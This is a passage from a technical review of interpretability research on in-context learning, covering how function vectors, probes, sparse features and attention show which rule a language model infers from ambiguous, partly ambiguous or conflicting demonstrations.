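An average coefficient of 0.5 is consistent with vectors that all blend the two rules (each coefficient near 0.5) and with vectors that each represent one rule, split evenly between the two (each coefficient near 0 or 1). An averaged function vector has the same ambiguity. The standard deviation of the coefficients separates these two cases, since it is near 0 in the first and near 0.5 in the second. It is less useful for cases in between. For example, coefficients spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29, but so do coefficients that are 0.21 for half of the prompts and 0.79 for the rest. Researchers therefore need to report the whole distribution over single prompts, for instance as a histogram.

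Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. When a monkey makes a perceptual decision, the firing rate of certain neurons, averaged over many trials, ramps up over time. Each decision might involve a gradual build-up, but sudden jumps at different moments could also average out to a ramp. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* reports recordings from many neurons at once, which made it possible to see a gradual, noisy build-up on individual trials.

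Language models are easier to study in one respect, because a model given the same prompt computes the same hidden states every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. A coefficient of 0.5 from one prompt is therefore not an average over runs in which different rules were active. If the model answers "walk" on half of the runs and "walked" on the others, the variation comes from choosing the answer at random after the hidden states are computed. If some vectors match one rule and some match the other, they must come from different prompts, and researchers can look for the cause by changing one part of the prompt at a time, such as the order of the demonstrations or the query.

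### Reading the vector with a trained probe

The mixing coefficient is a weighted sum of the entries of $v$, plus a constant, and the two references determine the weights. A linear probe has the same form, but training sets its weights so that the score separates labelled examples, here hidden states from copying prompts and from past-tense prompts. The probe can give less weight to entries that vary for unrelated reasons, so it may separate the rules better. In the small models that Yan and colleagues trained, however, linear probes recovered the same directions as averages did, provided that the task and the current token contributed separately to the hidden state.

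A probe trained on two rules has no category for anything else. If its weights matched those of the mixing coefficient, it would give $(2, 4)$ and $(0.8, 2.4)$ the same score, although only the second lies on the line. An intermediate score could mean that the vector blends the two rules, contains a third rule, or contains no rule.

One remedy is to add a category for "no rule". Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama 3.1 8B tasks with the same kind of input, such as finding the first noun or the first adjective in a sentence. They also included a "Null" task whose answer was a randomly selected word. They identified the task behind a hidden state by majority vote among the ten most similar ones. Hidden states for adjectives and prepositions overlapped with those for the Null task, which suggests that the model often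 hadn't worked out the rule.

The model was generally more accurate on tasks that were easier to identify in this way, but it can't always carry out a rule that can be read from its hidden states. When Han and colleagues changed the prompts to give a stronger signal about the task, they could identify the word-finding task from 97% of hidden states, up from 68%, but the model's own accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 34.4%.

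Similarly, the attention heads that represent a relation most consistently are mostly not the ones that drive the answers. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) ranked the heads of four models by how consistently each head's output reflects a relation, such as "is the opposite of", across different prompt formats. They also ranked the heads by causal indirect effect, which identifies function-vector heads. In every model, the top ten heads in the two rankings had at most one head in common.

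### Testing what the vector causes

Injecting a vector tests its effect directly. Researchers give the model diagnostic queries without demonstrations, such as "walk →", add $v$ to the hidden states, and count how often the model answers "walk" and "walked". They also need to inject $a$ and $b$ at the same layer and strength to check that each vector can produce its own rule's answer there.

Accuracy is a crude measure of the result. Kwon and colleagues argue that an injected vector should reproduce the whole probability distribution that the model has after the real demonstrations. Suppose the model gives "walked" a probability of 55% and "walk" 45% after the ambiguous prompt, but 95% and 5% after injection. Accuracy is the same in both cases because "walked" is still the most likely answer, even though the two answers are no longer nearly tied.

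As with the mixing coefficient, averages can hide what happens in individual cases. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors that researchers inject to push a model's behaviour in a chosen direction. The average effect was in the intended direction for each of the seven types of prompt used to make the vectors, but 29–43% of test cases moved the opposite way.

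Injection can work even where reading the hidden states fails. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared the two across 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models. Nadaf read the hidden states with the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-prediction step to earlier layers. In ten combinations, injecting a function vector worked but the right answer couldn't be read with the lens, and the reverse happened in only three. For capital cities in Llama 3.1 8B, injection gave 88% accuracy, while the right capital was among the lens's ten most likely words in less than 6% of cases, even at the best layer. But Nadaf used the lens to look for the answer, such as "Paris", in runs without demonstrations, so the lens's failure doesn't show that a probe trained to recognize the rule would fail after demonstrations.

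The most convincing evidence combines reading with intervention. Yan and colleagues trained a small model on sequences from three sources, each with its own rule for how one symbol follows another. They then replaced the part of the hidden state that their reference vectors describe with a mixture they chose, and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those the mixture implied, where 0 is a perfect match. The divergence fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they assigned the reference vectors to the wrong tasks, it was 0.14–0.20, so the match depended on which vector stood for which task.

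For two rules in a large model, researchers could change the mixing coefficient of $v$ without changing its distance from the line, and check whether the answer changes as predicted. They could also replace $v$ with $\lambda a + (1-\lambda)b$, much as Wang and colleagues inject a reconstructed function vector to see how much of the original's effect it keeps. If $v$ and its reconstruction had different effects, the part of $v$ off the line would matter.

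### Words and sparse features

Reference vectors and probes require researchers to choose the candidate rules in advance. Translating the outputs of some attention heads into words is more open-ended. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, did this for single heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For antonyms, some heads gave "opposite" and "reverse", which describe the task rather than answer it. Strengthening such heads corrected the model's answers to some prompts it had got wrong. Other failures came from a competing task, as when examples pairing products with their makers could also be read as pairing products with their countries.

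These words could reveal a rule that nobody had listed, but the evidence from any one head is weak. A head counts if, in at least 10% of prompts, one of its ten most likely words is on a list of terms for the task. Related rules may also share a description, since "past" fits both the simple past and the past participle. Translating a whole function vector into words is even less helpful. Nadaf mostly got meaningless fragments, even from vectors that gave over 90% accuracy.

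*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) breaks task vectors into smaller parts with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its activation is the amount of it in the sum. The main experiments used 23 tasks and Gemma 1 2B, a model with 18 layers.

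Decomposing a task vector directly with an autoencoder gave more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant, and the reconstructed vector was less effective than the original. One reason is that the task vectors were averages over many hidden states, while the autoencoders were trained on single ones. The researchers therefore used the direct decomposition as a starting point and adjusted the features to improve the model's answers when the reconstructed vector was injected into prompts without demonstrations. They also penalized the use of more features. Across several models, this removed 50–80% of the active features and preserved the vector's effect.

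The cleaned vectors contained features that carry out a task. About 90% of these features' activation fell on the arrows, just before the model gives its output. In ordinary text, the antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold", before the second word appears. Injecting one of these features at layer 12 usually improved the model's performance on a single task or a group of related tasks.

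Kharlapenko and colleagues also found features that detect a task. Nearly 97% of their activation fell on the outputs of the demonstrations, where the task has just been completed. They worked best when injected at layer 11, one layer earlier. Disabling a task's detection feature usually reduced the activation of the matching execution feature substantially. The link was unusually weak for two tasks: naming a person's profession and putting a verb into its "-ing" form.

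For an ambiguous prompt, detection features could show which rules the model detects in each demonstration, and execution features could show which rule it is preparing to apply to the query. After "put → put", detection features for both copying and the past tense might be active, while only one execution feature is active at the last arrow. We don't know whether this happens, since the 23 tasks weren't designed to be ambiguous.

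The cleaning step can't show which rule is active, because it selects features that improve the answers for a task chosen in advance. A fairer procedure would find each rule's features on clear prompts, then measure their activations after the ambiguous prompt without further adjustment. This could still fail for similar rules. For example, several translation tasks shared a general feature and needed another to specify the language, so activity in the shared feature alone wouldn't show which task was active.

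### Controls

The references $a$ and $b$ have to come from prompts with the same format, because otherwise the coefficient would mostly measure the format. Opiełka and colleagues compared function vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from an open-ended list and the other from multiple-choice questions. Vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B, even though the prompts illustrated seven different relations.

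The vectors' effects also depended on prompt format. For the query "salty", a vector from lists of English antonyms raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while one from multiple-choice antonym questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Reference vectors taken from written instructions would be no more reliable, since *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that instructions and demonstrations of the same task mostly involve different attention heads.

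The prompts for both rules should also use the same input words, such as "jump → jump" for copying and "jump → jumped" for the past tense. Their outputs still have to differ, however. Demonstrations in the ambiguous prompt, such as "put → put", repeat the input word, as every copying demonstration does and most past-tense demonstrations don't, so the coefficient might lean towards copying for this reason alone. Partly ambiguous prompts provide a check, because they contain the same unchanged verbs but only the past tense fits. If the coefficient leans towards copying even when the model goes on to answer "walked", the repetition is probably affecting it.

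Researchers should test the references and probes on words they didn't use to make them. Otherwise a probe could succeed by matching each word to the rule it appeared with. Nadaf kept a fifth of the input words out of each probe's training for this reason.

Prompts with shuffled labels, such as "put → spread, spread → cut", show what coefficient to expect when the demonstrations follow neither rule. If these prompts also give coefficients near 0.5, a coefficient of 0.5 isn't evidence of a blend. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses such prompts as a baseline, as do Todd and colleagues. The baseline isn't perfectly neutral, because shuffled past-tense outputs are still past-tense verbs.

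Probes need a second kind of shuffling control, an identical probe trained on randomly reassigned labels. Nadaf trained probes to predict the usual colour of an object, and the right colour was among their ten best guesses in 82–88% of cases. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 88–99%, because there are so few common colours that a probe can succeed without using the object. Without this control, Nadaf would have counted six false positives, one for each model.

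Finally, researchers should check several layers. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, compare how much vectors for the same task vary with how far apart the tasks are. For two tasks, their measure is

$$\frac{\mathrm{var}_a + \mathrm{var}_b}{|a-b|^2}$$

where $\mathrm{var}_a$ and $\mathrm{var}_b$ are the average squared distances of single-prompt vectors from their own reference. A low value means that the tasks are easy to tell apart. In several models, the measure fell through the early layers and rose again in the later ones, and its lowest point matched the layer where task vectors worked best. After that layer, the hidden state increasingly reflected the answer.

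One can use clear prompts to choose a layer before looking at the ambiguous prompts, and the coefficient should be similar at neighbouring layers. In the last layers, a diagnostic query like "walk" might produce different vectors only because the model is about to say "walk" or "walked". With a query like "cut", both rules give the same answer, so a difference between the vectors can't come from the answer.

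## What does the vector hold when only some examples settle the rule?

Some prompts mix ambiguous demonstrations such as "put → put", which fit both copying and the past tense, with demonstrations such as "jump → jumped", which fit only the past tense. A single demonstration of the second kind rules out copying. But the function vector draws on the whole prompt, including the ambiguous demonstrations, so it could represent only the past tense, or the past tense together with some copying.

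Bakalova and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both studied prompts of this kind. Their results aren't fully independent, since Aleksandra Bakalova and Michael Hahn worked on both studies, and both studies focus on Gemma-2 2B. But Bakalova and colleagues tracked the model's own answers while interfering with its processing, whereas Wang and colleagues extracted a function vector from each prompt and tested it by injection.

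### From separate demonstrations to one vector

In an attention head, the position collecting information has a vector called an attention query (unrelated to the query at the end of the prompt), and each position it can draw on has a key vector and a value vector. The head compares the attention query with each key and turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, so a position's key affects how much the head takes from it, while its value determines what the head takes.

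Bakalova and colleagues mapped which positions in a prompt need to pass information to which others for the model to do the task. To cut the link from one position to another, they replaced the keys and values passed along it with those from a prompt of random words in the same layout. The reduced model mentioned earlier, which processes each demonstration separately, keeps only the links from each input to its own output, from each output to the last token of the prompt, and from the query to that token.

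The full model also has links between demonstrations, which add a step called contextualization. In this step, the model revises its representation of each demonstration based on earlier ones, mostly in the lower half of the layers. In aggregation, attention heads at the last token collect information from the demonstrations' outputs, mostly in the middle and upper layers. Function-vector heads mainly take part in aggregation, so the function vector contains information from the revised representations.

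Contextualization, the passing of information between demonstrations, matters more for some tasks than for others, even when every demonstration is clear. With ten demonstrations, processing each one separately came close to the full model's accuracy on the past tense, but on capital cities it reached only 41%, compared with 88% for the full model. For capital cities, the links between demonstrations mostly pass on what kind of word to expect, such as countries for the inputs. When Bakalova and colleagues made these links carry information from other countries and their capitals, accuracy hardly changed.

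For the past tense, contextualization becomes important once the prompt is ambiguous. The researchers took 20 verbs that keep their form in the past tense and put some of them at random positions in past-tense prompts. They then compared the full model with separate processing and with an intermediate version that also links each demonstration to the next:

| Demonstrations | Ambiguous | Full model | Neighbours linked | Separate processing |
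|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 99% | 94% | 93% |
| 10 | 3 | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| 10 | 5 | 98% | 93% | 80% |
| 10 | 7 | 95% | 68% | 56% |
| 3 | 0 | 96% | 93% | 84% |
| 3 | 1 | 98% | 73% | 66% |
| 3 | 2 | 66% | 41% | 34% |

Processing the demonstrations separately works when three of the ten are ambiguous, but not when seven are. The wrong answers are mostly copies, so an ambiguous demonstration like "put → put" apparently makes the model more likely to copy when the rest of the prompt can't affect how the model represents it. An ideal learner would ignore this influence. The full model comes close to doing so with ten demonstrations, but its accuracy is 66% with three, only one of which is decisive.

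Linking neighbours isn't enough for the hardest prompts. To get back to 90%, Bakalova and colleagues had to restore more links, including links through the separators between inputs and outputs, which hardly matter on the ordinary tasks. They used this larger circuit to study what contextualization does.

### Which demonstrations does the model revise?

Contextualization could resolve the ambiguity in two ways, possibly at once. The model might revise its representations of the ambiguous demonstrations, so that "put → put" takes in information from "jump → jumped" and comes to represent the past tense. Or it might revise its representations of the decisive ones, so that "jump → jumped" encodes that its neighbours are ambiguous and gains enough influence to override them.

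To separate these hypotheses, Bakalova and colleagues used prompts with ten demonstrations, seven of them ambiguous. They replaced the keys and values that the last token receives from one kind of demonstration. The replacements came from prompts in which all the demonstrations were ambiguous or all were decisive. For example, a representation of "put → put" from an all-ambiguous prompt can't contain information from "jump → jumped".

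| Demonstrations replaced | Source of the replacements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| The seven ambiguous ones | All-ambiguous prompt | 90% |
| The seven ambiguous ones | All-decisive prompt | 94% |
| The three decisive ones | All-ambiguous prompt | 2% |
| The three decisive ones | All-decisive prompt | 46% |

Accuracy stayed at 90% when the replacements came from an all-ambiguous prompt. It should have dropped if the model relied on revised versions of the ambiguous demonstrations. The 2% result is easy to explain, because the replacement that produced it leaves the last token with only demonstrations that fit copying.

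The 46% result is more informative. In that test, the last token still receives representations of real past-tense pairs such as "jump → jumped", but the model formed them in a prompt with no ambiguous demonstrations. These representations work well when the whole prompt is clear but fail more than half of the time among seven ambiguous demonstrations. The representations of decisive demonstrations must therefore gain some information when ambiguous ones are also in the prompt, and the model needs that information to answer correctly.

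This evidence favours the second hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the ambiguous demonstrations stay unrevised. They may well pick up information about the past tense that isn't needed. Bakalova and colleagues also replaced keys and values together, so the test can't show whether revision makes the decisive demonstrations attract more attention, deliver different content, or both.

### One vector for each demonstration

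Wang and colleagues studied attention and content separately, in six models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used five ordinary tasks and five partly ambiguous ones:

- the past tense, with verbs like "let";
- converting simplified Chinese characters to traditional ones, many of which are the same in both systems;
- translating English into French, with words like "menu" that are the same in both languages;
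- translating English into Japanese, where some of the outputs are also correct Chinese;
- capitalizing words, where some inputs, like "Jupiter", already have a capital.

About two thirds of the demonstrations in each partly ambiguous prompt were ambiguous.

To find what demonstration $i$ contributes, they masked the model's attention so that the last token could draw only on that demonstration and the query. The summed output of the function-vector heads under this mask is the demonstration's own vector, $v_i$. They then tried to rebuild the function vector of the whole prompt as a weighted sum of these vectors:

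$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Least squares chooses the weights $w_i$ that minimize the total squared error. Each position in the prompt has one weight, which is shared across a whole batch of prompts. With five demonstrations, five weights must therefore fit many vectors, each with 2,304 entries in Gemma-2 2B.

The fit may be poor even though attention computes a weighted sum of values. A head's attention weights depend on the prompt and must add up to 1, so hiding the other demonstrations changes how much attention the remaining one gets. The weights also differ between heads, while the fit uses a single weight per demonstration for all heads.

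The fit was nevertheless close. In Gemma-2 2B, the mean cosine similarity between the rebuilt and real vectors was at least 0.925, and the mean $R^2$, the share of the variation in the real vectors that the sum accounts for, was at least 0.875. Wang and colleagues also injected the rebuilt vectors into prompts without demonstrations, which recovered at least 97% of the accuracy that the real vectors gave. With 20 demonstrations, the fit was looser. For partly ambiguous past-tense prompts in the same model, the cosine similarity was 0.87, the $R^2$ was 0.76, and injection recovered 88% of the accuracy.

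Vectors for the same task resemble each other anyway, so as a baseline for these figures, Wang and colleagues also tried to rebuild each function vector from the demonstrations of a different prompt for the same task. The cosine similarity was still often 0.80–0.85, and the $R^2$ 0.70–0.80. Much of the close fit therefore reflects what all prompts for a task share, and only the improvement over this baseline depends on the particular demonstrations. A second control, which shuffled the entries of the demonstration vectors and flipped some of their signs, removed almost all of the fit.

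The weights show how contextualization changes the balance between demonstrations. Here are the weights for past-tense prompts with five demonstrations, of which the second and fourth are decisive:

| | 1 (ambiguous) | 2 (decisive) | 3 (ambiguous) | 4 (decisive) | 5 (ambiguous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate processing | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| With contextualization | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

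With separate processing, the last demonstration has the largest weight even though it is ambiguous, and the two decisive ones have 46% of the total. With contextualization, the decisive ones have 77%. The third and fifth demonstrations then have weights near zero, but the first still has a weight of 0.21. Individual weights are uncertain because the vectors of different demonstrations are similar, which makes it hard for least squares to separate their contributions. A weight of −0.01 is effectively zero.

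### Attention moves to the decisive demonstrations

The changed weights suggest that the function-vector heads attend to different demonstrations after contextualization. Wang and colleagues first checked where these heads attend when the demonstrations are processed separately. On ordinary tasks, later demonstrations tended to get more attention. On partly ambiguous tasks, the heads already attended more to the decisive demonstrations. In Gemma-2 2B, on Chinese prompts with five demonstrations, the two decisive ones got 21% and 23% of the attention, and the other three got 12–15% each. In one of the six models, the decisive demonstrations got hardly any extra attention on this task.

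This initial preference comes from the keys. When Wang and colleagues replaced the keys of the ambiguous demonstrations with keys from decisive ones and changed nothing else, the preference disappeared and attention again depended mainly on position. Making the opposite replacement had a similar effect.

Contextualization shifts much more attention to the decisive demonstrations. In past-tense prompts with ten demonstrations, the third, sixth and ninth were decisive. With separate processing, these three got 32% of the function-vector heads' attention in Gemma-2 2B, little more than the 30% an even split over the ten demonstrations would give them. With contextualization, they got 61%, and their individual shares rose from 9%, 10% and 13% to 27%, 18% and 16%. The combined share of the seven ambiguous demonstrations fell from 54% to 34%, or about 5% each. The rest of the attention went to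 other parts of the prompt.

Wang and colleagues summarize how evenly the heads spread their attention with the normalized entropy:

$$\hat{H} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i}{\log n}$$

Here $p_i$ is the $i$-th demonstration's share of the attention that goes to demonstrations. The entropy is 1 when all shares are equal and 0 when one demonstration gets all the attention. For the past-tense prompts with ten demonstrations, contextualization reduced the entropy from 0.98 to 0.88. For English to Japanese, it fell only from 0.99 to 0.98, so some kinds of ambiguity shift attention much less.

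On ordinary tasks with ten demonstrations, contextualization instead moved some attention from later demonstrations to earlier ones and left the entropy above 0.99. The model concentrates its attention only when some demonstrations are more informative about the rule than others.

### Attention or content?

The shift in attention happens alongside an improvement in the function vector, but it might not cause the improvement. Contextualization also changes the values, and therefore the content that the heads collect. An identity from Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, makes the two routes explicit. The output $u$ of any attention head at the end of a prompt is

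$$u = s\,u' + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \alpha_i c_i$$

where $u'$ is the output that the head would have if it couldn't see the demonstrations and $s$ is the share of its attention that goes elsewhere. The sum runs over the positions in the demonstrations, $\mathcal{C}$, with $\alpha_i$ the attention to position $i$ and $c_i$ the value there. The identity is exact for every prompt. Contextualization can change what the demonstrations contribute through the weights $\alpha_i$, through the values $c_i$, or through both.

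Wang and colleagues tested each route by combining two runs of the model, one with contextualization and one with separate processing. They took the attention queries and keys from one run and the values from either the same run or the other, which gives four function vectors. $F(a, c)$ is the model's accuracy when one of these vectors is injected, where $a$ is 1 if the attention comes from the contextualized run and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is defined the same way for the content. The total benefit of contextualization is $F(1,1) - F(0,0)$.

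The benefit of changing the attention may depend on whether the content has changed too. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, deals with this by averaging over both orders in which the changes could happen:

$$\phi_{\text{attention}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big)$$

$$\phi_{\text{content}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F(0,1) - F(0,0)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F(1,1) - F(1,0)\big)$$

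Suppose accuracy is 20% with neither change, 50% with contextualized attention alone, 25% with contextualized content alone, and 60% with both. Changing the attention adds 30 points if done first and 35 if done second, so its share is the average, 32.5 points. Changing the content adds 5 points if done first and 10 if done second, so its share is 7.5 points. The two shares always add up to the total gain, which here is 40 points.

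In the real experiments, attention usually contributed more than content. Across 180 combinations of model, partly ambiguous task, prompt length and demonstration order, attention contributed at least 5 points in 146 and content did so in 56. Content reached that threshold without attention in only three combinations, and neither reached it in 31. On ordinary tasks, contextualization often made little difference through either attention or content.

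The effect of content was less consistent. Both routes contributed in 20 of the 30 partly ambiguous cases in Gemma-2 9B, but in only three in Gemma-2 27B. In some settings, the contextualized values made the vector worse. So attention explains most of the benefit, but we can't assume that the content of the demonstrations stays the same.

### What directs the attention?

A head's attention depends on how well the keys match the attention query at the last token. The model computes this attention query from both the demonstrations and the query in the prompt. To find out which matters more, Wang and colleagues either swapped the demonstrations for some from an unrelated task or replaced the query. They recorded the attention query from the altered prompt and put it into a run on the original one.

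On most partly ambiguous tasks, the demonstrations mattered more than the query. In one case from Wang and colleagues, the vector's accuracy fell from 52% to 19% when the attention query came from a prompt with different demonstrations, and to 39% when it came from a prompt with a different query. Changing the demonstrations moved attention from the decisive demonstrations to the ambiguous ones, while changing the query mainly reduced total attention to the demonstrations.

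Capitalization was the main exception. There, changing the query disturbed the choice between demonstrations more than replacing all the demonstrations did, and it lowered accuracy more. This is plausibly because a lowercase query such as "silver" resembles the inputs of decisive demonstrations such as "indigo → Indigo" but not those of ambiguous ones such as "Jupiter → Jupiter". The exception also answers the objection that replacing the demonstrations does more damage on other tasks only because it changes many more words. If that were the reason, we would expect it to do more damage on capitalization too.

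The exception means that the same demonstrations can carry different weights with different queries, so a function-vector coefficient measured with a lowercase query might not apply to a query that already has a capital letter.

The attention query seems to contain surprisingly little information about the rule. In exploratory tests, Wang and colleagues took the query from prompts whose demonstrations followed a different mapping, such as repeating each input or mapping outputs back to inputs. The resulting function vectors were often about as accurate as the originals. Demonstrations of the right general kind may therefore be enough to direct attention, even if they show the wrong rule. If so, the query would be a poor place to look for the rule the model has inferred.

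### How the two studies fit together

The results on attention may explain the puzzling 46% in the experiment by Bakalova and colleagues. Suppose decisive demonstrations gain keys that attract attention mainly when ambiguous ones are present. Replacing those keys with keys from an all-decisive prompt would remove the advantage, and the seven ambiguous demonstrations would regain much of their influence. Accuracy would then fall to around the 56% seen with separate processing.

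This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment with keys alone. Their two-by-two test switched the keys and attention queries together for the whole prompt. It also measured how well a vector works when injected at the best layer and strength, which can differ from its effect in the original run.

On five ordinary tasks, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys that the last token receives from the outputs of the demonstrations with keys from other prompts for the same task. This barely changed accuracy, and replacing the attention query also had little effect. These results need not conflict with studies in which attention matters, because when every demonstration shows the same rule, it makes little difference which ones a head attends to. Attention can select a rule only if the demonstrations differ in what they reveal, as they do in a partly ambiguous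 prompt.

### Is the losing rule still in the vector?

Bakalova and colleagues show that the model doesn't have to remove copying from the ambiguous demonstrations to answer correctly. It still answered 90% of queries correctly when the last token received seven representations from an all-ambiguous prompt, so the decisive demonstrations overrode whatever those seven contributed. But the experiment measured only answers, which could be the same whether the vector contains no copying or contains both rules with the past tense stronger. It wouldn't be unusual for the model to contain both, since *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* reports that probes detect both rules in the intermediate layers when one demonstration contradicts the rest.

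The attention measurements suggest that copying gets less weight but still contributes to the vector, since ambiguous demonstrations still get 34% of the attention in the ten-demonstration prompts. We can roughly estimate the mixing coefficient by assuming that every ambiguous demonstration contributes the reference vector for copying, every decisive one contributes the reference vector for the past tense, and attention alone sets the proportions. With separate processing, ambiguous demonstrations get 54 of the 86 percentage points of attention that go to demonstrations, so the share of copying would be 0.63. With contextualization, they get 34 of 95, so the share would fall to 0.36 and the vector would be mostly past tense.

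The least-squares weights give a lower figure. In prompts with five demonstrations, the ambiguous demonstrations have 54% of the total weight when demonstrations are processed separately and 23% when they are contextualized. Both estimates probably exaggerate the amount of copying, because "put → put" also fits the past tense and may contribute something of both rules. Its contribution could also shift towards the past tense during contextualization.

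Wang and colleagues didn't compare their vectors with a reference for copying, so they didn't measure this share directly. The closest they came was comparing average vectors from partly ambiguous prompts with averages from all-ambiguous and all-decisive prompts. They kept the contextualized attention fixed and replaced the values from separate processing with contextualized ones. This tended to move the partly ambiguous average closer to both other averages, but farther and more consistently towards the all-decisive one.

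The all-ambiguous average isn't a reference for copying, because a model may infer either rule from a wholly ambiguous prompt. It was also similar to the all-decisive average to begin with; their cosine similarities were typically well above 0.6 and often above 0.8. A vector can therefore move towards both averages by gaining more of what they share, such as the format or the fact that the words are verbs. So even if the new values had removed everything that the ambiguous demonstrations contribute, the vector might not have moved away from the all-ambiguous average.

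Wang and colleagues analyse a simple model with one layer and one attention head that has to tell two tasks apart. Its training objective penalizes wrong answers, large vectors and outputs that change too sharply with the vector. They prove that any optimal solution that does better than chance gives ambiguous demonstrations no attention when a decisive one is present.

The proof first shows that, for a given query, an optimal solution must produce the same vector for every prompt whose demonstrations determine the same task. Deleting the ambiguous demonstrations from such a prompt therefore can't change its vector. If one is added back, the head outputs a weighted average of that demonstration's vector and the task's vector. The two vectors differ, so the average equals the task's vector only if the added demonstration has a weight of zero. Gemma-2 2B shifts attention away from ambiguous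 demonstrations, but each still receives about 5%, well above zero.

Real models could also remove the losing rule without ignoring the demonstrations that suggest it. A decisive demonstration might subtract the copying rule from the vector as well as add the past-tense rule. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, found something similar in Llama-3 8B Instruct. The model had to infer a number $k$ from pairs such as "12 → 19" and "40 → 47", where $k$ is 7. If the signal from one demonstration contained an error, the signals from later demonstrations often pointed in the opposite direction and partly cancelled the error.

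The weighted sum of Wang and colleagues allows for cancellation, because the vector of a decisive demonstration can point away from copying. The attention on ambiguous demonstrations would then overstate how much copying remains in the total. No one has shown that this happens with word tasks like the past tense.

The choice of heads adds another uncertainty. Hu and colleagues searched for heads that worked well together and found 33 whose summed outputs gave 85% accuracy on the addition task. The 33 heads with the highest average indirect effects, the measure Wang and colleagues use, gave only 31%. A function vector built from heads chosen one at a time might likewise miss some of the copying signal, or a signal that cancels it.

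Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by computing the mixing coefficient for partly ambiguous prompts with and without contextualization. If contextualization only reduces the weight of the ambiguous demonstrations, the coefficient for copying should fall to about 0.2 to 0.4 in prompts like these. If the decisive demonstrations cancel copying, the coefficient should be close to 0 even though the ambiguous demonstrations still get a third of the attention.

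## Do conflicting examples produce a blended vector?

Neither rule fits every demonstration in a conflicting prompt, whereas a partly ambiguous prompt still has one correct rule. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) was the first study of the task vectors that conflicting prompts produce. The researchers found that a language model can do several tasks at once after such a prompt, and called this task superposition.

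### Several answers from one prompt

The researchers gave GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B prompts with 20 demonstrations of each task, in random order. In one set of tasks, the model adds two numbers and gives the sum in digits, English, French or Spanish. A prompt might include "11+26 → 37", "33+13 → quarante-six" and "30+25 → fifty-five", and end with the query "91+83 →". The query doesn't indicate which form to use, so "174", "one hundred and seventy-four", "cent soixante-quatorze" and "ciento setenta y cuatro" are all reasonable answers.

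A model writes only one answer at a time, so the researchers calculated the probability of each possible answer. If an answer consists of the tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$ and $p$ is the prompt, its probability is

$$P(u_1, \dots, u_N \mid p) = P(u_1 \mid p)\prod_{j=2}^{N} P(u_j \mid p, u_1, \dots, u_{j-1})$$

For one prompt with equal numbers of demonstrations of the four tasks, the four answers had probabilities of about 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%, leaving about 2% for all other outputs. The 52% answer was probably the one in digits, which comes first in the researchers' numbering of the tasks.

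These figures come from a single prompt, and therefore from a single set of hidden states. A model that used only one rule per prompt would have given nearly all of the probability to one answer. But the split in probability could arise anywhere in the model, so it doesn't show that one vector contains all four tasks.

The researchers tested Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on six tasks that start from a two-digit number: repeating it, negating it, adding one, subtracting one, doubling it and squaring it. Larger models generally had more of the six right answers among their six most likely outputs.

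The larger models also matched the proportions of the demonstrations more closely, as measured by KL divergence, but the match was still poor. For an even mixture of the six tasks, the best score was around 1.5. By the researchers' formula, a model would score about 1.5 if it gave one answer 94% of the probability and split the rest among the other five. With the two distributions swapped in the formula, the same score could mean that the model divided its output among three tasks and nearly ignored the other three.

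A model can learn to divide its output between two tasks without training on mixed lists like those in large models' training text. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on one task at a time, and it still divided its output when a prompt contained demonstrations of two tasks. This may be because a few demonstrations often fit several tasks, so even single-task training rewards a model for spreading its probability across those tasks early in a prompt. The model might then do the same with contradictory demonstrations, which it never saw in training.

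### Where the mixed vectors lie

The researchers extracted task vectors from Llama-3 8B, following the definition of Hendel and colleagues. They used two sets of tasks. In the first, the model was given a pair of numbers and had to copy the first, copy the second, or add them. In the second, it had to write a two-digit number in French, German or Italian. They took the vectors from layer 14 for the first set and layer 19 for the second, because injecting them worked best at those layers.

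They then plotted vectors from single-task prompts and mixed prompts on two axes. When a prompt mixed two tasks, its vector lay roughly on the line between the vectors for those tasks, at a point that depended on the proportions. When it mixed all three equally, the vector lay near the middle of the triangle. We would expect roughly this if a function vector is close to a weighted sum of the demonstrations' contributions, as Wang and colleagues found.

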